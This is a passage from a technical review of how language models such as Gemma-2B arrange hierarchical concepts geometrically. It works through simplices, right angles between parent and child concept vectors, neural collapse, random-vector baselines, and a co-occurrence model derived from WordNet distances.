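Park and colleagues use these plots to assemble a picture of the whole hierarchy. The choice between plant and animal is a segment, the choice among four classes of animals is a tetrahedron, and the choice among dog, tiger and elephant is a triangle. These shapes have one, three and two dimensions, each set perpendicular to the others, so together they take up six. Mathematicians call this combination a direct sum, and it relies on the right angles between levels as well as on the simplices.

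The evidence for the simplices is much weaker than the evidence for the right angles. It is a plot, with no measure of how far the reptile corner is from the plane through the other three, or of how many words are closest to the corner of their own class. Park and colleagues chose axes that contain the corners, and on such axes almost any three vectors form a triangle and almost any four form a tetrahedron. They describe held-out words only for the WordNet tests, so the coloured words in the plots may be the ones that determined the corners. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that random categories also form simplices.

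A better test would project held-out fish words onto the mammal, bird and reptile vectors and check whether the projections are near zero. If they were, the simplex would follow from the argument above.

### From simplices to polytopes in the published version

At a workshop in Vienna in July 2024, Park and colleagues presented the simplex theorem as the second of their two main results. In the abstract of the ICLR version and in their April 2025 conference talk, they referred to polytopes instead, and they left the theorem out of the talk. They did not withdraw the theorem, and a footnote in the published paper refers readers to an appendix for a proof that the polytope of a "natural" category is a simplex.

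The change matters because any four vectors have a convex hull, whereas a measurement could in principle show that they don't form a tetrahedron. Park replied that the contribution was giving concept vectors a length, from which the polytopes follow.

### Regular simplices from training

Another line of theory starts from how networks learn, and part of it does predict equal sides. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues reported a pattern they named neural collapse in image classifiers trained until the loss was close to zero. The last-layer activations of all images with the same label shrink to a single point, and the points for different labels end up equally far apart, so "car" is as far from "truck" as from "dog".

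If the K corners of a regular simplex are centered at the origin, the cosine between every pair is −1/(K − 1), which is an angle of 120 degrees for three labels and 109.5 degrees for four. No K vectors can all be further apart in angle, because the squared length of the sum of K unit vectors is K plus K(K − 1) times their average cosine. A squared length can't be negative, so the average cosine can't be below −1/(K − 1).

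The prediction holds only when each training example has exactly one correct label, all labels are equally common, and training continues until the loss nears zero. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) note that the simplex's sides become unequal when label frequencies differ. They also point out that the usual proofs treat each activation as a vector that training can place anywhere, so the theory leaves out the content of the input.

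In a language model the labels are words, so full neural collapse would put "dog" as far from "cat" as from "sandwich" and erase the differences in similarity that make a hierarchy visible. Neural collapse therefore doesn't explain why mammals and birds in particular should form a simplex.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, keep the free vectors but let several words follow the same context. They start from a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, and enter 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average. The singular value decomposition splits this table into independent components, each with a strength called its singular value. These components give the word vectors in the same way as for the co-occurrence matrix, with singular values in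 place of eigenvalues. The theory describes the vectors' directions in the limit of unlimited training and assumes at least as many dimensions as words, whereas Gemma-2B has far fewer dimensions than words.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "dog", "cat", "oak" and "rose". The recipe gives these distances:

| Contexts in the training text | Dog to cat | Dog to oak | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each word | 1.41 | 1.41 | Regular tetrahedron |
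| One for each word, one shared by dog and cat, one shared by oak and rose | 1.41 | 1.65 | Tetrahedron with unequal sides |
| Only the two shared contexts | 0 | 1.19 | Line segment |

The first row reproduces neural collapse. In the second row, the shared contexts separate animals from plants. The third row produces no tetrahedron because nothing in the text distinguishes "dog" from "cat". A simplex therefore requires words that the contexts distinguish, and a regular simplex also requires those words to be interchangeable in the table.

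Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a model on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest component separated plants from animals, and the next one separated mammals from other animals. They connect this order to work by Saxe and colleagues, who solved the training of simple linear networks exactly in 2013 and applied the solution to semantic learning in 2019. In these networks, components with larger singular values are learned faster. In the table's second row, the component that separates animals from plants has a singular value of 1.73, compared with 1 for the one that separates dog from cat, so the network learns the broad distinction first. Saxe and colleagues' theory is about this order of learning and doesn't require equal sides.

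### Semantic shapes before the collapse

Long stretches of text rarely occur twice, so most contexts in a training set have only one next word. This is one condition for neural collapse, yet language models still represent similarities between words. Zhao and colleagues studied this puzzle with small transformers and artificial languages. In the simplest language, each input contains a shade of red or blue, a variant of one of four shapes, and a meaningless identification number. The correct output is one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The training set has 800 inputs.

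Zhao and colleagues measured the inner products between activations and compared them with two targets. The first target defines the similarity of two inputs as the number of attributes they share, and the second defines it only by whether they have the same label. After 30 passes through the data, the inner products in the largest model, which had eight layers and 64 dimensions, followed the number of shared attributes. By 10,000 passes, the model's activations had moved towards the regular simplex of neural collapse, while those of smaller models had moved less.

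The early target is close to the geometry Park and colleagues describe. In an exact match, colour would form a line segment and shape a regular tetrahedron, in perpendicular dimensions. The eight labels would then occupy four dimensions rather than the seven they need to form a simplex, so only the individual attributes form simplices in this phase. A large language model may stay in such a phase if training stops long before it has memorised its text, but experiments on 800 inputs can't establish that.

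### Simplices of languages, and corners that move

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) looks for the same shapes among human languages in Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. In whitened coordinates, three related languages form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. Each shape is roughly perpendicular to the vector for the languages' family, such as Germanic. More similar languages are closer together, so the sides are unequal. This agrees with Park and colleagues, whereas full neural collapse would make the sides equal. The evidence again consists of projections onto two and three dimensions, so it has the same weakness as the plots for Gemma-2B.

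All these shapes have fixed corners, which is accurate for unembedding vectors but not for activations, which change with the text. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how far context moves activations in 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They placed each of about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in five others that asked the model to think of, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. Each word moved in its own direction, and the leading principal component of the movements accounted for only 7 to 15% of their variance. If every word had moved by the same vector, any simplex would have kept its shape.

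Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, and concrete words deviated less than abstract words from the average direction of movement. A tetrahedron formed by the activations for four animals would therefore have different side lengths from one sentence to the next. It could still be a tetrahedron in every sentence, because its corners only have to stay independent.

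## The same shapes from nonsense categories and random vectors

Four random vectors almost always form a tetrahedron, so the tetrahedron of animal classes might also appear in a model that has learned nothing about animals. In 2024 Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq, Euan Ong, Neeraj Kayal and Nandi Schoots made this objection in a post and extended it to the right angles between parents and children. Their post later appeared in the ICLR 2025 blog track as *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, whose abstract calls both results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

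### Emotions, nonsense words and an untrained matrix

Golechha and colleagues ran the original code, with the original settings, on different words. In one test, they asked ChatGPT for words for each of six emotions, such as "mirth" and "bliss" for joy and "anguish" and "melancholy" for sadness. They plotted the words in the plane of two vectors, one for sadness and one for emotions in general. The joy words scattered around zero along the sadness axis, but Golechha and colleagues had expected negative values because joy and sadness are opposites.

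Park and colleagues' theory instead puts joy words at zero, like all other words outside "sadness". Golechha and colleagues object that if opposites are perpendicular, steering in both directions is impossible. Subtracting the sadness vector would make sad words less likely without favouring joy words over unrelated words such as "flower", but someone who wants to steer towards joy can add the joy vector minus the sadness vector.

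Park replied that the plot contained no vector for joy. He estimated one from the same word lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, which doesn't quite fit either view, since the two are neither opposed nor perpendicular. The cosine between sadness and the step from joy to sadness was 0.68. The theory doesn't predict a right angle there, since neither emotion is the parent of the other. The two cosines imply that the joy vector is about 0.88 times as long as the sadness vector. If each vector is close to the average of its words, joy words average about 0.2 along the sadness vector, on a scale where sadness words average 1. The theory predicts an average of 0, so the sadness vector would make joy words somewhat more likely than it should.

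For the nonsense test, ChatGPT produced five lists of about 100 unrelated objects each, one of which begins with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The plots showed the same apparent right angles and simplices as those for animals. The lists consist largely of concrete objects, whose vectors in Gemma may have something in common, so they are not quite random. In the remaining test, which avoids this problem, Golechha and colleagues kept the animal words but replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones, and the right angles and polytopes appeared again.

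### Why the listed words land near the corners

These plots are persuasive partly because the way they are made nearly guarantees the result. A reader commenting on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* pointed out that the mammal words also help determine the animal vector, so they fall on the positive side of both axes. The reader added that, judging by the code, the vertical axis is the mammal vector minus its component along the animal vector, which would make the two axes perpendicular by construction. Both points apply equally to the original plot of mammals and animals.

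A rough calculation, which neither paper makes, shows how strong the effect is. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about ±1/√2,048, or ±0.022. If 100 random vectors of length 1 form a nonsense category and their average is the concept vector, each vector's inner product with the average is 1/100 from its own contribution, plus or minus about 0.0022 from the other 99. The average's squared length is also about 1/100. Dividing by it gives the scale on which the theory puts members at 1 and all other words at 0. On that scale, the 100 words are at about 1 ± 0.22 and all others are at about 0 ± 0.22.

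So a list of random words can look like a good concept, and the words in several such lists will gather around separate corners. Testing a held-out word shows that a category is nonsense, because the word lands near 0 like any other. Most WordNet categories passed this test, so the evidence that they have concept vectors still stands, but the objection undermines the evidence that these vectors have a special arrangement.

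For the simplices, Golechha and colleagues argue that the convex hull of a few points has no volume in a 2,048-dimensional space, so a random point has no chance of falling inside it. They add that even with more categories than dimensions, a theorem by Bárány and Füredi implies that it would take an enormous number of categories to enclose another random point.

This doesn't quite prove that the points form a simplex, because each corner of a square also lies outside the convex hull of the other three. But the plane through three points also has zero volume in 2,048 dimensions, so a fourth random point will almost surely lie outside it and form a simplex with them.

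### Right angles from shared words

The right angles need a different explanation, because the child's words are also on the parent's list, so the parent and child vectors are not independent random vectors. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary vocabulary of six tokens in six dimensions. They assume that whitening makes the six token vectors, a, b, c, d, e and f, perpendicular, and we can give each length 1. The first three tokens form an invented category, "blegg", and token a alone forms a subcategory, "lant". The categories mean nothing, so any right angle between them must come from the lists.

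Golechha and colleagues use the sum a + b + c as the parent vector and state that it is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent. It isn't:

(a + b + c) · (a − (a + b + c)) = 1 − 3 = −2.

The mistake is in the length. Park and colleagues' length rule makes a concept vector as long as the average projection of its words on its direction. The direction here is (a + b + c)/√3, and each of the three words has a projection of 1/√3 on it. The parent vector is therefore the average, p = (a + b + c)/3, and

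p · (a − p) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The correction strengthens the objection. Two meaningless categories have exactly the 90° angle that the theorem predicts for "animal" and "mammal", just because their lists share a word.

The same arithmetic gives the general condition for a right angle. If the parent vector p is the average of the words on its list, then p · p is the average inner product of those words with p. The difference between child and parent is therefore perpendicular to p exactly when the child's words have the same average inner product with p as the whole list. According to Park and colleagues, a trained model meets this condition because every animal word is equally "animal". Perpendicular word vectors of equal length also meet it, because each has the same inner product with p.

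Whitening also subtracts the average vector, a step omitted from the example. After this subtraction, the cosine between any two of the six vectors is −0.2 instead of 0, so they point to the corners of a regular simplex. The vectors are still interchangeable, so the right angle remains.

Gemma-2B can't make the vectors for its 256,000 tokens all perpendicular to one another in 2,048 dimensions. Golechha and colleagues reply that random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so invented hierarchies should still produce approximate right angles, with cosines about 0.022 away from zero. They conclude that cosines for real hierarchies would have to be clearly smaller than this to count as evidence. But Gemma's vectors are not random, so the angles they would form for an invented hierarchy have to be measured.

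### Random parents

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the revised paper includes several. The table gives the cosines that Park and colleagues report between the parent's vector and the difference between child and parent. Under the theory, these should be 0. "Shuffled" means they randomly reassigned Gemma's unembedding vectors among the tokens. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the same cosine for perpendicular word vectors of equal length, when each concept vector is an average of word vectors and the child list is between a quarter and a half as long as the parent list.

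| Parent | Words used for each estimate | Gemma's vectors | Shuffled vectors | Perpendicular vectors (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True parent | All | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 0 |
| True parent | Separate random 70% | Close to 0 | Around −0.2 | −0.16 to −0.24 |
| Random concept | All | Far from 0 | Not given | −0.45 to −0.58 |

Park and colleagues used the random parents to test whether the right angles are a by-product of high dimensions. They reasoned that if nearly all vectors are perpendicular, the cosine should stay near 0 when another concept replaces the parent. They found a cosine far from 0 and concluded that high dimensions alone don't explain the result.

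The six tokens show why this doesn't follow. Replace the parent {a, b, c} by the unrelated group {d, e, f}, whose vector is q = (d + e + f)/3. The child vector a is perpendicular to q, but the difference a − q contains q with a minus sign:

q · (a − q) = 0 − 1/3 = −1/3.

The length of q is 1/√3 and the length of a − q is 2/√3, so the cosine is −1/3 divided by 2/3, or −0.5. None of these vectors means anything. The cosine is far from 0 because q and a are perpendicular, the situation Golechha and colleagues describe.

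For a child list of m words and an unrelated parent list of n words, the same calculation gives a cosine of −√(m/(m + n)). A child list of 50 words and a random parent list of 200 would have a cosine of −0.45. The theory and the objection both predict a cosine near 0 for the true parent and far from 0 for a random one, so comparing the two parents doesn't show which is right.

Park and colleagues use the same kind of baseline for three levels, with a random parent and a random grandparent, and find cosines away from 0, again because the random parent appears in both steps with opposite signs. If the child, parent and grandparent vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the two steps is again −0.5.

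### Random words in nested lists

A fair test of the objection removes the meaning from the lists but keeps their hierarchy. The words must be random, while each list keeps its size and each child list remains part of its parent list. Shuffling the vectors meets these requirements. In Park's example, the child list might become "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the parent list would then contain those three plus, say, "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

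When Park and colleagues used all the words on each list, the shuffled hierarchy had right angles too. The revised paper attributes this to set inclusion (the parent list contains the child list), and an appendix derives the right angles for random vectors by treating the concept vector as an average. The two sides therefore agree that the right angles measured on complete lists, which were the original evidence, would have appeared in any hierarchy of lists.

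In the heatmap of cosines between concepts, parents and children remained similar after the shuffle, again because they share words. With perpendicular word vectors, a child that has a quarter of its parent's words has a cosine of 0.5 with the parent. But siblings such as "mammal" and "bird", which were similar in Gemma, became nearly perpendicular. Shared lists and high dimensions therefore can't explain the siblings' similarity in Gemma, so it must come from how training arranged the words. This makes sibling similarity better evidence than parent-child similarity that Gemma represents the hierarchy.

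### Separate samples of words

Park and colleagues estimated each concept from its own random 70% of the words on its list to remove the effect of shared words, so a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The cosines for Gemma's vectors stayed close to 0, while those for the shuffled vectors moved to around −0.2, about nine times the typical size of the cosine between random vectors. They found the same contrast between steps across three levels, and concluded that the right angles reflect meaning.

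The sampling itself should produce a value close to −0.2. Suppose the parent has 200 perpendicular word vectors of length 1 and the child has 100 of them. The parent's sample then has 140 words and the child's has 70, with about 49 words in both. The inner product of the two averages is 49/(140 × 70), or 0.0050, and the parent's squared length is 1/140, or 0.0071. These two numbers are equal for the complete lists, but sampling makes the parent's squared length larger, so the cosine is −0.24. If the child has 50 of the 200 words, the cosine is −0.16.

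Gemma's vectors avoid this shift because words in a real category resemble one another. If animal words share a large component, their average changes little when 30% of them are missing. With random words, the average depends much more on which words are in the sample. The comparison shows that words in Gemma's categories resemble one another in a way that words in random lists don't, which the objection as Golechha and colleagues stated it can't explain. The held-out projections had already shown much the same thing.

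It is less clear that the comparison shows a hierarchy. A parent category called "mammal or tool" could be made from equally long lists of mammal words and tool words. The words within each list have similar vectors, so the averages would hardly change between separate samples. The parent's average would be (m + t)/2, where m is the mammal vector and t is the tool vector. If m and t are perpendicular and both have length 1, the inner product of the parent with m minus the parent is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. An arbitrary combination of two real categories would therefore pass the test that random words fail.

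With four times as many tool words as mammal words, a simple average would give a cosine of −0.51 instead. But the estimator that Park and colleagues use favours directions on which all the listed words have the same projection, which would move the cosine back towards 0. How far it would move in Gemma has to be measured. A test would build parents from real but unrelated categories, match them in size to WordNet's parents, and estimate every vector from separate samples. If the invented parents had cosines as close to 0 as the real ones, we could infer from the right angles that the categories are coherent, but not that one belongs inside the other. The revised paper doesn't include this comparison.

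## Deriving the geometry of hierarchies from which words occur together

The words in Gemma's categories resemble one another, and the right angles between parents and children seem to depend on this resemblance. In May 2026, Nava and Wyart proposed that the resemblance arises because people mention birds near fish and other animals more often than near flowers. They build this pattern into M*, the matrix that records how far the co-occurrence of two words departs from chance, and derive from it where the vectors of a whole hierarchy should lie. Their model has no output layer, so it can show whether the geometry appears without Park and colleagues' requirements on steering.

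Wyart and others had already explained word analogies in this way in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025). They describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as "royal" and "female", and assume that each attribute multiplies the co-occurrence rate of two words by its own factor. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so each word vector is a sum of one contribution per attribute, and king − man + woman equals queen exactly. Earlier experiments had found that analogies survive even when all pairs like king and queen are removed from the counts. The model reproduces this because the other words in the vocabulary also carry information about the attributes.

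A hierarchy doesn't fit this scheme well, because the choice between bird and fish exists only for animals. Nava and Wyart therefore replace the list of attributes with a distance.

### Co-occurrence and distance in WordNet

The distance between two words is the number of parent-child steps between them in WordNet. In Nava and Wyart's main example, "organism" has the children "plant" and "animal", "plant" has the children "flower" and "tree", and "animal" has the children "bird" and "fish". "Bird" is one step from "animal", two from "fish" and four from "flower".

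To measure distances across WordNet, they kept the nouns that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. They assigned each WordNet meaning the word that most exclusively has that meaning, according to WordNet's usage counts, which left 11,735 words. When a meaning had several parents, they used the one furthest from the top of WordNet, and they skipped any ancestor that had no word.

They took the word counts from the English Wikipedia of November 2023. After deleting everything except WordNet nouns, they counted pairs up to 16 remaining words apart, giving closer pairs more weight. They then sampled 5,000 pairs at each distance from 0 to 6 and averaged the entries of M*. The averages fall roughly exponentially with the distance d:

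f(d) = 1.967 · e<sup>−1.235d</sup>.

The function f is called the kernel. In the parallel derivation for months, Karkada and colleagues use the same matrix and another exponential kernel, with the time between two months as the distance. The table gives the values of f and the co-occurrence rates they imply, both calculated from the formula. The word pairs only illustrate the distances, and their actual counts may be quite different.

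| Distance | Example | f(d) | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 | 120 times |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

The effect is on averages, and it is weak beyond two steps. The error bars in Nava and Wyart's plot show the uncertainty of each average, not the spread of individual pairs, which could be much larger. The theorems assume that all pairs at the same distance have the same entry in M*.

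Average co-occurrence still fell with distance when Nava and Wyart compared only pairs of words whose nearest common ancestor was at the same depth in the tree. They made this comparison because close pairs tend to have a more specific common ancestor, as "bird" and "fish" have "animal", and this alone could explain why they occur together.

### What follows from swapping two branches

The theorems are about trees in which every word above the bottom level has two children. Swapping the two branches below any word in such a tree leaves all distances unchanged. This symmetry determines the form of the eigenvectors of M*, the lists of numbers (one per word) that multiplication by M* only rescales.

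Each of the other five words in the example, for instance, is as far from "bird" as it is from "fish". Multiplying M* by a list with 1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for the other words gives each word the value f(distance to "bird") − f(distance to "fish"). This value is f(0) − f(2) for "bird", −(f(0) − f(2)) for "fish" and 0 for the other words, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue f(0) − f(2).

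The same cancellation works for whole branches. Give "plant" the value *p* and its two children the value *q*, give "animal" −*p* and its children −*q*, and give "organism" 0. Multiplying by M* again leaves "organism" at 0 and gives the two branches opposite values, though *p* and *q* may change. With the fitted kernel, and in units of 1.967, a calculation that Nava and Wyart don't print gives

new *p* = 0.915*p* + 0.532*q*,

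new *q* = 0.266*p* + 1.070*q*.

The list is an eigenvector if *p* and *q* scale by the same factor. This happens when *q* = 0.87*p*, with a factor of 1.38, and when *q* = −0.58*p*, with a factor of 0.61.

Nava and Wyart's first theorem generalises these examples. The eigenvectors of M* can always be chosen so that each is one of two kinds:

- A depth eigenvector has the same value for all words at the same depth.
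- A split eigenvector belongs to one branching word. It is zero outside that word's descendants and has opposite values on the two branches below it, and within each branch its values depend only on depth.

The example has three depth eigenvectors, two split eigenvectors for "organism", and one each for "plant" and "animal", for a total of seven. The theorem holds for any kernel. An appendix extends it to trees with more than two branches if all words at the same depth have the same number of children.

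### Broad splits before fine ones

The second theorem orders the eigenvectors. It requires the kernel to be positive and to decrease with distance, as the fitted kernel does.

The largest eigenvalue then belongs to a depth eigenvector in which all words have the same sign. By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, a symmetric matrix with only positive entries has a leading eigenvector with only positive entries, which rules out a split eigenvector because it has both signs.

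The leading split eigenvector of each branching word gives every word in one branch a positive value and every word in the other a negative one. Its eigenvalue is at least as large for a word higher in the tree as for a word lower down. The splits therefore appear in order from broad to fine, so the split between plants and animals comes before the split between bird and fish.

The leading eigenvalue of a split is the largest value of *v* · M*v* among lists *v* of length 1 that have the form of that split. One such list for the plant-animal split uses only the words "plant" and "animal" and gives their children zeros. Those two words are two steps apart, just like "bird" and "fish", so this list gives f(0) − f(2), the eigenvalue of the bird-fish split. Including the children can only raise the maximum, so the leading eigenvalue of the plant-animal split is at least as large.

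The next table lists the five leading eigenvectors for the example. The numbers are again calculated from the fitted kernel and do not appear in the paper. Each eigenvector has length 1, and the eigenvalues are in units of 1.967.

| Eigenvalue | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.76 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 1.38 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
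| 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |

The remaining eigenvalues are 0.61 and 0.54, and all seven add up to 7, as they must. "Bird" and "fish" have the same entries in the first two rows, so a plot of the first two principal directions puts them at the same point and separates only plants from animals.

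The leading splits are ordered from broad to fine, but depth eigenvectors can fall between them. In a tree with one more level, for a total of fifteen words, the same kernel has eigenvalues of 1.98 for the first depth eigenvector, 1.71 for the broadest split, 1.38 for each of the next two splits, 1.12 for a second depth eigenvector, and 0.92 for each of the four finest splits.

The eigenvalues may also determine the order of learning. In the simplified version of word2vec that Karkada and colleagues solved, the model learns one eigenvector at a time, and each takes a time roughly inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. If the seven words were the whole vocabulary, the bird-fish split would take about one and a half times as long to learn as the plant-animal split. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found a similar order in their model of next-word prediction with a squared loss. With a weighted version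 of that loss, the model learned all the components at once, so broad distinctions don't come first in every kind of training.

### Fifteen-word trees in word vectors and in Gemma

Nava and Wyart tested the theorems on fifteen-word trees from WordNet. They found 21 words that could be the root of such a tree, including "organism" and "cognition", and sampled up to 5,000 trees for each. Trees with the same root can share many words, so they are far from independent tests.

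They compared the theory with two sets of vectors for the same words. They computed the first set, which they call word2vec embeddings, directly from M* using Karkada and colleagues' method, with 2,048 coordinates per word and no training. A good fit for these vectors means that the counts of individual words follow the tree pattern, which the averages alone don't guarantee. The second set is the whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, the model that Park and colleagues tested.

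Comparing eigenvectors one by one would be misleading. The flower-tree and bird-fish splits have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of them is an equally valid eigenvector, and small deviations in the counts determine which mixture appears. Deviations can also mix eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are nearly equal. Nava and Wyart cite a bound that limits this mixing to the size of the deviations divided by the gap between the eigenvalues. In the seven-word tree, the eigenvalues of the finest splits and the second depth eigenvector differ by only 0.04, while the eigenvalue of the plant-animal split differs from any other eigenvalue by at least 0.39. It should therefore take much larger deviations to mix the plant-animal split with other eigenvectors.

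Nava and Wyart instead compare the spaces that the k leading eigenvectors span. Let the columns of V<sub>k</sub> be the k leading eigenvectors of the theoretical table of inner products for a tree's words, and let those of U<sub>k</sub> be the leading eigenvectors of the measured table. The agreement is

g(k) = ‖U<sub>k</sub><sup>⊤</sup>V<sub>k</sub>‖² / k,

where the double bars mean adding up the squares of all entries of the product. It is 1 if the two spaces coincide, and k/15 on average if one of them is random. Summing g(k) − k/15 over all k gives a single score for the tree, which is about 0 for random vectors and can't exceed 7.

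For the "organism" example, the leading eigenvectors of both sets looked as predicted. The first had the same sign for all words, the second separated plants from animals, and later ones made finer splits. Across the 21 roots, both sets matched the theory much better than vectors that Nava and Wyart shuffled among all the words. The paper shows the agreement only in plots, so it is hard to tell how far Gemma is from a perfect match.

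A stricter control shuffled the fifteen vectors within each tree, which keeps the words and their similarities and changes only which word is in which position. The agreement fell again, so it depends on how the words are arranged and not only on their being related. None of the controls for the right angles tested whether the arrangement matters. However, a high score doesn't show that Gemma reproduces every split. The score adds up the agreement at all levels, so vectors in which only siblings resembled each other would probably also beat a random arrangement.

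The result is fairly robust to the choice of tree size and kernel. With seven-word trees, most of the 144 possible roots still scored above the control. A kernel that falls as a power of the distance worked about as well as the exponential one.

The agreement also held when Nava and Wyart centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them. The right angles between parents and children had disappeared under the same change, so the splitting pattern is the more robust finding. The unwhitened test is also closer to the theory, which describes unwhitened word vectors.

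### Right angles without a steering requirement

Nava and Wyart then ran Park and colleagues' test of parents and children on Gemma's vectors and on theoretical vectors built from the fitted kernel and the WordNet distances alone. The theoretical vectors therefore contain no information about how any particular word occurs in text. They again estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words. The table gives the cosines between the parents' vectors and the vectors from parent to child.

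| Vectors | True parent | Random parent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Close to 0 | Far from 0 |
| Built from the kernel | Close to 0, but not exactly 0 | Far from 0 |

Using random parents adds as little here as it did in Park and colleagues' own test. Using separate samples is more informative, because it moved the cosine away from 0 for shuffled vectors but not for the vectors built from the kernel. The theoretical vectors also passed the test on held-out words, which had larger projections on their concept's vector than random words did.

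The seven-word tree shows where the right angle comes from. The "organism" concept is the average of all seven word vectors, and the "animal" concept is the average of "animal", "bird" and "fish". The difference between the two concepts is at exactly 90 degrees to the "organism" concept if the animal words have the same average inner product with "organism" as all seven words do. The plant branch mirrors the animal branch, so the two branches have equal averages, and only the word "organism", which is in neither branch, keeps the angle from being exactly 90 degrees. With the fitted kernel, the cosine is −0.02, and the same calculation gives −0.04 for the parent "animal" and the child "bird". With complete lists, random vectors would also give a near-right angle, so the calculation explains the angle but isn't further evidence for it.

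Equal projections follow partly from the same symmetry. The "animal" concept has the same inner product with "bird" as with "fish", so adding it to an activation wouldn't change the odds of one word relative to the other. Park and colleagues required steering vectors to have this property, which here results from the shape of the tree. The symmetry doesn't extend to words at different depths. The concept's inner product, in units of 1.967, is 0.53 with the word "animal" but 0.46 with "bird".

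The vector for a parent concept can therefore be roughly perpendicular to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's without any mechanism specific to hierarchies. It is enough that words closer in the hierarchy occur together more often and that training turns co-occurrence into inner products. The right angles in Gemma are thus not evidence by themselves for Park and colleagues' account over this one.

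Nava and Wyart write that the geometry "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it", which goes further than their evidence. They show that co-occurrence is enough to produce the geometry in a simple model, but Gemma could have the same geometry both because of co-occurrence and because it is useful. The order of the splits doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because Park and colleagues' theory doesn't specify the lengths of the steps between concepts. If all the steps had similar lengths, the broad splits would have the most variance under their theory too, since more words share them.

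The theoretical vectors give the same pattern of results as Gemma's but with more variation, so in this respect Gemma is closer to Park and colleagues' ideal than the co-occurrence model is. This may be because the kernel gives distant members of a category almost nothing in common. The cosine between the theoretical vectors of two words is 0.085 if they are siblings, but only 0.007 if they are four steps apart. Most pairs in a large category are far apart, so an average over a sample depends heavily on which words are in it. Gemma's categories may be more coherent because the model learns from more than counts of word pairs, but Nava and Wyart didn't test this.

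Nava and Wyart also tested only part of WordNet, using subtrees with exactly two children at every branching word. Real branches differ in size and shape, and swapping two unequal branches changes the distances, so the symmetry argument fails. Nava and Wyart regard irregular trees as distorted versions of symmetric ones. Words with several meanings are another difficulty, because the tests give each word one place in the hierarchy while the Wikipedia counts include its other meanings. A transformer can use context to tell the meanings apart, but the theory does not model this.

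No one has also derived the pattern for a transformer such as Gemma, as opposed to word2vec. A transformer's unembedding vectors could plausibly show the same pattern, because it learns to predict the next word from text in which the same words occur together. Researchers could test more directly whether co-occurrence causes the pattern by training two small models on the same text, removing the passages that mention birds and fish together for one of them, and comparing the resulting vectors. Korchinski and colleagues' work suggests that removing a few pairs might have little effect, so the change would probably have to extend to many related words.

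## Parent and child concepts in the layers before the output

Park and colleagues, and later Nava and Wyart, tested hierarchies in language models only on unembedding vectors. Earlier layers are harder to test because they have no fixed vector for "dog" and no agreed way of whitening.

### Whitening the activations themselves

In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) whiten activations using the covariance of those activations, to stop the few directions with the most variance from dominating every cosine. They describe this as following Park, Choe and Veitch, who instead used the covariance of the unembedding vectors. The two choices can give different angles.

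To keep the probabilities the same, any rescaling of the unembedding vectors must be offset by the inverse rescaling of the activations. Suppose the unembedding vectors vary ten times as much along one coordinate as along another. Whitening them divides the first coordinate by ten relative to the second, so the activations' first coordinate must be multiplied by ten relative to their second. Whitening the activations by their own covariance does this only if they vary a tenth as much along the first coordinate as along the second. In general, the two covariance matrices would have to be inverses of each other, up to a constant factor. Shang and colleagues call their method a simple approximation and don't test this condition.

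The study covers 44 models with public weights: 19 language models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Bloomz families, and 25 image models. It uses the activations after every layer, averaged over all tokens for the language models, and keeps 500 principal components. The concepts are classes from the labelled image collection ImageNet-22K that also appear in a list of common words. Each concept's vector is the average over the members of its class, and the parent, child and sibling relations between concepts come from WordNet.

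The second and third columns of the table give their average cosines. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the cosines for four perpendicular vectors of equal length whose "parent" is their average.

| Cosine between | True parent | Random concept instead of the parent | Four perpendicular vectors (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child and parent | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Child minus parent, and parent | 0.00 | −0.71 | 0 |
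| Child minus parent, and sibling minus parent | −0.30 | 0.73 | −0.33 |

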